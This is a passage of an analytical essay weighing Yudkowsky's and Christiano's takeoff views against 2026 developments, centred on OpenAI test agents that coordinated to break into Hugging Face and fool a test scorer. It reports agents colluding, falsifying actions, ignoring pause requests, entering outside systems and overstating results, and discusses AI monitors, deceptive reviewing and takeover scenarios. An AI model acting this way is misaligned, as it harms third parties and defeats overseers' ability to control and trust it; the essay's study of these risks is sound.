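| An OpenAI program solves two past IMO problems, early 2022 | Almost 5 years |
| AI reaches silver level at the IMO, July 2024 | 2 years and 4 months |
| AI reaches gold level at the IMO, July 2025 | 1 year and 4 months |

Christiano was right that AI would spend years at levels people could recognise and compare with their own, rather than leap from hopeless to superhuman, as he thought Yudkowsky's view implied. But AI then went from winning gold to solving a famous open problem in less time than most master's degrees take. A talented student who wins gold at 18 usually needs many more years of study to do original research, and hardly any gold medallist ever solves a famous open problem.

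In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October.

The crossing isn't complete, since two expert mathematicians, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, were still able to simplify and strengthen the proof that the Anthropic model had found. Christiano's claim also covered many tasks, so one fast crossing can't refute it. Progress may be especially fast in mathematics, because an AI can practise without a laboratory or customers, and a computer can check any proof written in a formal language. But the gold-medal models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which suggests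 that rapid progress doesn't require automatic checking of every answer.

If more dangerous abilities develop at the same pace, researchers might have a year or two to study systems about as capable as human experts. That would be far longer than the two-hour gap Yudkowsky once imagined between a slightly weaker AI and a lethal one, but still very little time to find a new alignment method, test it and get every leading company to use it.

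## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies now use AI to write code, run experiments and look for ways to train better models. If each better model speeds up work on the next, progress will accelerate. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. People might then have much less time than the year or two that the pace of AI mathematics suggests. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect the process to end in AI far beyond human ability. They disagree about how much of it people will foresee and whether AI could help solve alignment in time.

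### Two models of self-improvement

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if its multiplication factor is just below 1 and grows if it is just above. After 1,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 37% of the original neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 272%. For AI, the factor would be the number of new improvements that each improvement makes possible. With any factor above 1, the process keeps growing, but with a factor of 0.9, ten improvements lead to nine more, then to about eight, and the process stops after about 100 improvements in total.

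Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre AI might come only a month or even an hour earlier. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. Astral Codex Ten quotes an older paper in which Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times as fast as human ones. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and all the years of thinking between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He doubted that they would still need a year and a half to produce each new generation of computer chips.

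The comparison with a pile leaves out how long a generation lasts, which in a reactor is a small fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, a factor of 1.001 per round wouldn't triple the rate of improvement even after 1,000 rounds, or 83 years. A factor of 2 would multiply the rate a thousandfold in ten months. So how far AI is past the threshold and how quickly it can finish a round matter more than whether it has crossed the threshold.

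Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, raised a different objection, that a nuclear pile loses neutrons but AI doesn't lose its improvements, so any AI that can keep improving itself is "critical" in some sense. He imagined an immortal Elon Musk who could edit his own brain and took a year to find his first improvement. The second might take longer, because Musk would have used up the easiest idea, or it might come sooner, because he would be slightly cleverer. There would be an explosion only if the gain in cleverness outweighed the loss of easy ideas.

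Christiano expects AI to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it. He doesn't think the ability to self-improve is a crucial threshold. In his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, he said AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were. He looked for the point at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, after allowing for every realistic delay. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three months.

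| Months since AI first doubled the speed of research | Speed compared with humans alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 6 | 4 times |
| 9 | 8 times |
| 10.5 | 16 times |
| 11.25 | 32 times |

The intervals of 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on add up to one year. Some physical limit would stop research from becoming infinitely fast, but Christiano's gradual account still ends abruptly. The first six months bring one doubling, and all speedup beyond 32 times happens in about the last three weeks.

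The intervals halve because this calculation assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each doubling needed 1.5 times as much work as the last, the intervals would shrink by only a quarter each time and add up to two years. If each doubling needed twice as much work, the intervals would stay at six months, and if it needed more than that, they would lengthen. Christiano's model therefore also has a threshold, but researchers near it would notice little, because the intervals there hardly change from one doubling to the next.

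Christiano said he would be wrong if the field always had to wait for a human gatekeeper, because AI could then never double the field's speed. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. By then the AI could be far more capable than the researchers it replaced.

### What could hold AI research back

Tom Davidson has built an economic model of this feedback. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and superintelligence to follow within a year.

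One of Davidson's rough calculations shows why the last stage could be so quick. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, the doubling needs 40,000 years of work. He assumes that a doubling will be about 100 times harder by the time AI matches humans, and so need 4 million years of work. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that could train such a system could run about 100 million copies, enough to do the work within weeks.

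That assumes the copies never have to wait for a new chip factory, a long training run or a human decision. Davidson allows for delays with a standard formula from economics. Suppose AI does a share *a* of research and multiplies its output there by *x*, while people do the rest at their old speed. With the value Davidson chose for how badly slow tasks hold up fast ones, the speed of research as a whole is

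1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/√*x*)²

However large *x* becomes, the speed can't exceed 1/(1 − *a*)². The limit is 4 times the old speed if AI does half the research, 25 times if it does 80%, and 100 times if it does 90%. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters much more than automating the first few, so steady progress in automation could produce the kind of late surge that Yudkowsky expects. People would still see research moving several times faster than before, unless AI automated the last tasks very quickly.

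Yudkowsky could reply that any AI able to do most AI research will be able to do all of it. Alexander disagrees, because interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve certain problems.

### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had run for less time than people worked. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

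OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for two task lengths.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

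By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher now uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000.

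These estimates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If they hand over harder ones as agents improve, the success rates understate progress. In its September analysis, OpenAI also relied on an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that agents did very little high-level planning. In June, Anthropic described a larger role for its own models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company said people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work.

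AI has done less well at inventing things. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which models had to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models in the main test had never seen the human method, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so the test couldn't show what they would have invented without it.

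That is only one method, and AI may invent more easily when it can quickly measure the result. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable contributed new ideas in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly made small adjustments, such as cutting the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

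Agents did worse when experts judged a whole piece of research. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes tests by CRUX, a Princeton project that gives agents questions from unpublished research and asks the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering for two questions, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers.

METR has tried to measure the combined effect. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

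Christiano's series also starts when AI has doubled the speed of research and ends a year later, but METR's finding doesn't quite meet his condition. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. In 2022 he predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year of value in other fields. His median guess was about $1 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have annual revenue of about $130 billion. Customers get more value than they pay for, so his lower figure could still be right, but AI seems to be speeding up AI research earlier than he expected relative to its effect on the rest of the economy.

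METR also tracks how long a task AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used to estimate that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer keep increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

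In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some difficulties are long-standing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take many more tasks, and that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can take over a researcher's job for that long.

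### Whether recent gains look smooth

Christiano expects AI to get better at research gradually, so sudden jumps in other abilities would be some evidence against his view. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

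A model's setup can greatly affect its performance. MINT reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public problems under the official setup, which discarded its private reasoning after every move. Its score rose to 38.3% when testers let it keep that reasoning and summarised its older actions instead of deleting them. Yudkowsky would expect a small change to have such a large effect, although the model itself had not changed. An AI company could get a similar jump overnight by giving its research agents better memory.

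The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores also took eight months, and models with middling scores appeared in between. Two rival companies then reached high scores in the same month, which fits Christiano's picture of a crowded industry. Scores on other tests have risen at very different speeds. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

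Hacking ability gives a clearer measure of a jump, because Epoch AI compared it with the earlier trend. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo had been about ten years ahead of its trend. Mythos's jump was much smaller, as he predicted for a field with heavy investment. But a seven-month lead is a larger gain when AI improves quickly. If an ability grows tenfold a year, a model seven months ahead of trend is almost four times as good as expected.

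Yudkowsky doubts that smooth trends help much. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the early GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a test of how well programs predict text. Gwern, another commenter, answered that no one could tell from the scores when the models would become useful. Christiano offered to forecast jobs, revenue or performance on any benchmark instead, and asked Yudkowsky to suggest a better measure if he disliked these. The speed of AI research would be a good measure, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to show whether progress has been smooth from month to month.

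### Using AI to solve alignment

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that AI will be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time AI can double that pace, he expects it to speed up alignment research greatly as well. He therefore rejects the idea that self-improvement would quickly make AI lethal while alignment research stayed at its old pace. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this doesn't solve the alignment problem, since AI might fail to solve it just as people have.

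If AI sped up capabilities and alignment research equally, alignment could still come too late. Suppose that without AI's help, researchers would need four years to build a lethal AI and eight years to learn how to align it. If AI made all research four times as fast, they would build the lethal AI in one year and learn how to align it in two. Governments would also have one year to act instead of four. For alignment to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, or companies would have to devote a larger share of their AI labour to alignment.

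AI may well help alignment less than it helps capabilities research, because developers can easily tell whether a change has raised a model's score but can't yet test whether a method will align a superintelligence. AI's alignment work so far fits this pattern. The agents that beat human researchers in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked on faults that existing benchmarks could measure. The agents in the CRUX tests had no such score, and expert judges rejected their work. OpenAI hopes that automated research will help solve alignment, but it wrote in September that it couldn't assume progress in alignment would keep pace.

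Christiano thinks people could check the AI's work, because in virtually every field checking work is much easier than producing it. For instance, mathematicians were able to follow and simplify this autumn's AI proofs, though they hadn't found the proofs themselves. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's 2022 list that the effects of an AI's plan depend on facts about the world that people don't know. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold. If people can foresee everything a plan will do, he says, the AI that made it is much weaker than they are in that field.

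Most alignment research would be easier to check than a plan to change the world, because it consists of experiments that other researchers can repeat and arguments they can examine. The danger is greater if the AI is deceptive. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results, 50 of which contain a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 90% of ordinary flaws. If the flaws are accidental, reviewers will miss about five. If a deceptive AI planted them using information about the reviewers' methods, it will have picked flaws that reviewers tend to miss, and they might miss most of the 50.

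Developers could ask a second AI to look for such flaws, but Yudkowsky thinks two advanced systems might make a deal. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a machine, and one that secretly wants to make paperclips checks it. The designer commits to sharing the universe with the checker if the checker approves the design. He admits that this only works if the checker can verify the commitment, which an AI of human-level intelligence couldn't do. So the argument leaves open whether AI at about that level could do enough alignment research before anyone builds something stronger. Christiano's hope depends on AI doing so, and if the intervals shrink as he describes, such systems might be the best available for only a few months.

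### Pivotal acts and smaller measures

A company that aligned its own AI would still face danger from AIs built by others. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the first developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. He concludes that the first developer must perform a pivotal act, one large action that stops anyone else from building a lethal AI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need.

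He also thinks no pivotal act is possible with an AI too weak to be dangerous. If a weak AI were enough, people could probably do the job themselves, but they can't because rivals of about equal strength would oppose them. An AI strong enough to find and destroy the world's chips would be strong enough to kill everyone if its alignment failed. Developers would therefore have to align a very powerful system on the first critical try, with no safer task that would both give them practice and solve the problem.

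Christiano thinks the whole idea is misguided. A company powerful enough to destroy every rival's chips could also impose a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. International limits on AI would be an unusual political success, but he thinks they are much more likely than Yudkowsky's estimates of survival allow.

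He would rather rely on many smaller contributions. Aligned AI could advance alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the danger and use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow. For example, a hostile AI can't use a security flaw that someone has already fixed. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

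A gradual takeoff could also spoil a plan for a pivotal act. Raemon, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten, points out that a developer couldn't assume the world would stay roughly the same until its AI was ready, because other systems might already have changed which actions were possible. He finds a gradual takeoff more frightening than a sudden one. Fairly simple systems might kill everyone first, and even if people dealt with those, they would still have to face self-improving ones.

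Smaller measures can be enough if their effects accumulate. If unaligned AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving the next ten years. If a series of measures halved that risk every year, to 5% in the second year and 2.5% in the third, the chance would be about 81%, even though no single measure was decisive. But the risk would have to keep falling while more developers became able to build dangerous AI, and some are already close behind. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model anyone can download matches the cybersecurity scores that leading closed models reached six to seven months earlier. At that pace, defenders who get early access to a powerful model have about half a year before attackers can run something similar without a company's safeguards.

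## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but hundreds joined in. The break-in is some evidence on two questions Yudkowsky and Christiano had long disagreed about: whether AI systems would act together against people, and whether a warning would come in time to help.

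### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without the safeguards it uses for customers. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software.

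In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI, read records of the agents' private reasoning and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

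The agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how an automated scorer worked than to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right code for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the code in the intended way, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

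The scorer they feared didn't exist. OpenAI's version checked only the code, so the agents could have had full marks without attacking anyone.

According to OpenAI, the agents had run programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories by 13 July. They then turned back to OpenAI's own research network. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's finding that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

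### Whether AI systems would unite against people

Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to examine each other's code in order to make deals that leave humanity out, like the one between his staple-maker and paperclip-maker. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this is unlikely to matter for early systems. He expects them to be so messy that one AI will have to judge another much as people would, by watching how it behaves. He complained that Yudkowsky identifies things that matter in the long run and then asserts without argument that they matter soon.

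The July agents cooperated in the way Christiano described, using the ordinary methods people use with strangers. They introduced themselves, asked for help, divided up the work and set up mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages digitally, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

But the agents cooperated quickly even though they couldn't read each other's code. When one of them showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Christiano's correlated automation failure would spread in a similar way but on a vastly larger scale, with each defection making others more likely.

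Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, called this "enlightened self-sacrifice" and worried that AI systems are better at coordinating than humans and much faster.

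The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen a code they weren't supposed to have. The agent that invented one kind of risky experiment dropped its own attempt when it decided the danger to its task was too great. Agents also ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

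The agents mostly disregarded people and did not set out to harm them. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had falsified, apparently in small trials of ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, so the case is a poor test of Yudkowsky's argument about patient concealment.

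A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". Even an agent central to the attack vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had recognised it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it now had permission.

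### Copies of a single model

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies can predict each other without inspecting each other's code because they tend to make the same choices. Suppose each of 700 identical agents can run an experiment that lowers that agent's chance of passing by 1 percentage point and raises every other agent's chance by 0.01 points. A selfish agent will refuse if it treats the others' choices as fixed, but it will agree if it expects its copies to decide exactly as it does. In that case, the other 699 experiments raise its chance by about 7 points, for a net gain of about 6.

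In the reasoning that the investigators quote, agents talk more about helping "peers" than about calculations like this. Training is a simpler explanation. OpenAI trains some agents to hand work to one another, and it thinks the unauthorised communication began when that habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. The research model had also trained during weeks when agents had an improvised message board. OpenAI found that severe unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. If finding other agents helped a model score well, gradient descent would have strengthened the habit.

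The incident shows that copies of one model can cooperate on a large scale even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. A developer that asks ten copies to check an eleventh shouldn't count them as ten independent safeguards. The incident doesn't show that systems with different goals would make a deal. These agents all wanted to pass the same kind of test, and one agent's pass took nothing away from another's, so they had nothing to divide. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is slight evidence that different models can cooperate, but both models came from the same company and had the same tasks.

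Yudkowsky could answer that a takeover might need nothing more than copies of one model working together. A company that automates its research will run huge numbers of copies of its best model, and the fictional AI Sable took over by working with copies of itself.

Christiano also replied that good safeguards don't have to rely on what AI systems want. Developers could reward a system for raising convincing objections to other systems' proposals, and keep searching until they found one that did this well. For Yudkowsky to be right, AI systems would have to be inclined to cooperate with each other, and this kind of training would have to fail to produce a useful critic. Christiano accused him of jumping between the two claims, but allowed that he might have misunderstood. Christiano also doubted that AI would be too persuasive for people to judge such debates. Developers would be training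 it mainly for research, so he thought it more likely to surpass humans at research than at manipulation.

No one had rewarded the July agents for exposing one another, so their silence is weak evidence about this proposal. Other AI systems did help expose them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted system first flagged the attack, and that AI agents then helped reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI also has an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning, but no such monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI says the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well the monitor works, because OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

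The METR and Redwood investigators had more trouble. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read records that no human team could have read in the time, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. This shows how an AI check could fail without anyone realising, but it isn't a test of Christiano's method, because the investigators hadn't trained the model as a critic.

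### The warnings before the break-in

Christiano expects harmful AI failures to get larger before any catastrophe, though he fears that people who are good at stopping small ones may never see a medium-sized one. Yudkowsky expects people to misread a warning or patch only the fault they have seen. If they do stop, he expects a competitor to carry on. The months before the break-in are a small test of both views, because OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing.

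| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it needn't stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Fixed known faults and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages |
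| 8 July | Built a new message board | Had restarted the tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Investigated an alert, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

In two months, the failures grew from a note about a missing file to an attack on another company, much as Christiano expected. He had feared that the medium-sized failure would never occur, but it did, only because the repair of the smaller one didn't last. The agents had a new message board about a day after testing resumed.

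That fits Yudkowsky's warning in MIRI's 2022 list that a problem may return after a first patch has suppressed it. It is a weak test of his view, though, because OpenAI was fixing a security fault and wiped the agents' messages by accident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI also missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the July failure didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered. This was an ordinary organisational failure, which a company can correct without solving alignment. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

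The agents were trying to undermine their developer's means of judging them, but the public misunderstood this motive for about five weeks. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, which made the incident look like cheating on an exam. Platformer corrected this in August, after the independent investigation.

Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, admits making the same assumption before joining the investigation. Cases of cheating from six months earlier typically involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. Compared with those, the incident feels to Cotra "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. After another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might be motivated to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.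 Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of this within six months. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and gain control of its research, while governments and armies grew dependent on its systems.

The 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. One commenter asked how the agents would get from there to physical power, and another suggested that they were only trying very hard to finish their tasks. That may be true of these agents, but a system that breaks into other companies to finish a task is dangerous whatever its motive. Cotra also doubts that people will get another warning this clear, because later agents may cover their tracks better and companies may hide the problem. Christiano had worried that competent repairs would eliminate the medium-sized warnings, but concealment would eliminate them without making anyone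 safer.

### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It isolated the research model, paused some of its training, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Yudkowsky would expect this training to fix only the faults OpenAI has just seen. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says it wants methods that would work on those too.

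Other companies soon disclosed break-ins. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal their actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

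In October, Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune and The Business Times, one Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

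Four leading developers have reported such cases, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The disclosures also support Christiano's expectation that many survivable failures would come before any catastrophe.

It is less clear how much effect the warnings have had. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that people had already ignored many similar signals. Its first example is from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful attacks. But people were directing the AI, so this was more a warning about misuse than about loss of control. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of agents escaping a company's control and doing something that would be a serious felony for a human, and says the attack still hasn't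 had the attention it deserves.

Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the statement "very important" on a visit to Congress. When a reporter asked about deceleration, Altman rejected the word and spoke of pacing instead, according to remarks Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*. Few of the questions that day were about Hugging Face. By September the mood in Washington had shifted enough for Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to introduce a ban on superintelligence. *AI #185* described the ban's passage as no longer crazy to imagine. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

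In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is doubtful evidence that warning shots work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments in the meantime, and its rivals are free to keep training.

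Yudkowsky's prediction about competitors therefore looks better than his prediction that developers would misread the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both recognised the danger and slowed some of their work. But OpenAI had still released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. A pause at one company also does little to stop other developers, and OpenAI had warned in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities like those of its July agents.

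Christiano was not much more optimistic. He wrote in 2022 that even if people agreed about the risk, there was a good chance the world would respond in "a totally unproductive way". The response so far has been better than that. Companies have disclosed embarrassing failures, let outsiders investigate and added monitoring that would probably have caught the July attack, but these measures don't limit how capable the next systems will be.

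### The call for an international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Their institute, MIRI, was campaigning for this before the break-in. At the end of June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentioned its opinion piece in The Hill, which urged the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt on frontier AI development.

The proposal has to be worldwide because of an argument Yudkowsky made in his 2022 list. As chips and methods improve, weaker and weaker developers become able to build a lethal AI. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. By this reasoning, neither a six-week delay at one company nor a law that binds only American companies can be enough.

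Soares wrote about the July events in The New York Times, and the newsletter Against Moloch recommended his piece for explaining why the break-in was a big deal. Yudkowsky and Soares discussed the break-in again in September, in the retrospective they wrote with Sabien a year after their book. Christiano also pointed to recent incidents that month when he joined the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, where he can push for safer development without waiting for a treaty.

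The break-in strengthens one premise of the case for a halt, that a leading company can lose control of systems it is testing and not notice for days. But someone who accepts everything in the two August reports could conclude only that companies need better isolation and an AI monitor on every test. The case for a halt also depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such measures will fail against a much more capable system. The break-in can't settle whether that claim is true, because the agents were careless about being seen by people and the monitor that might have caught them was switched off.
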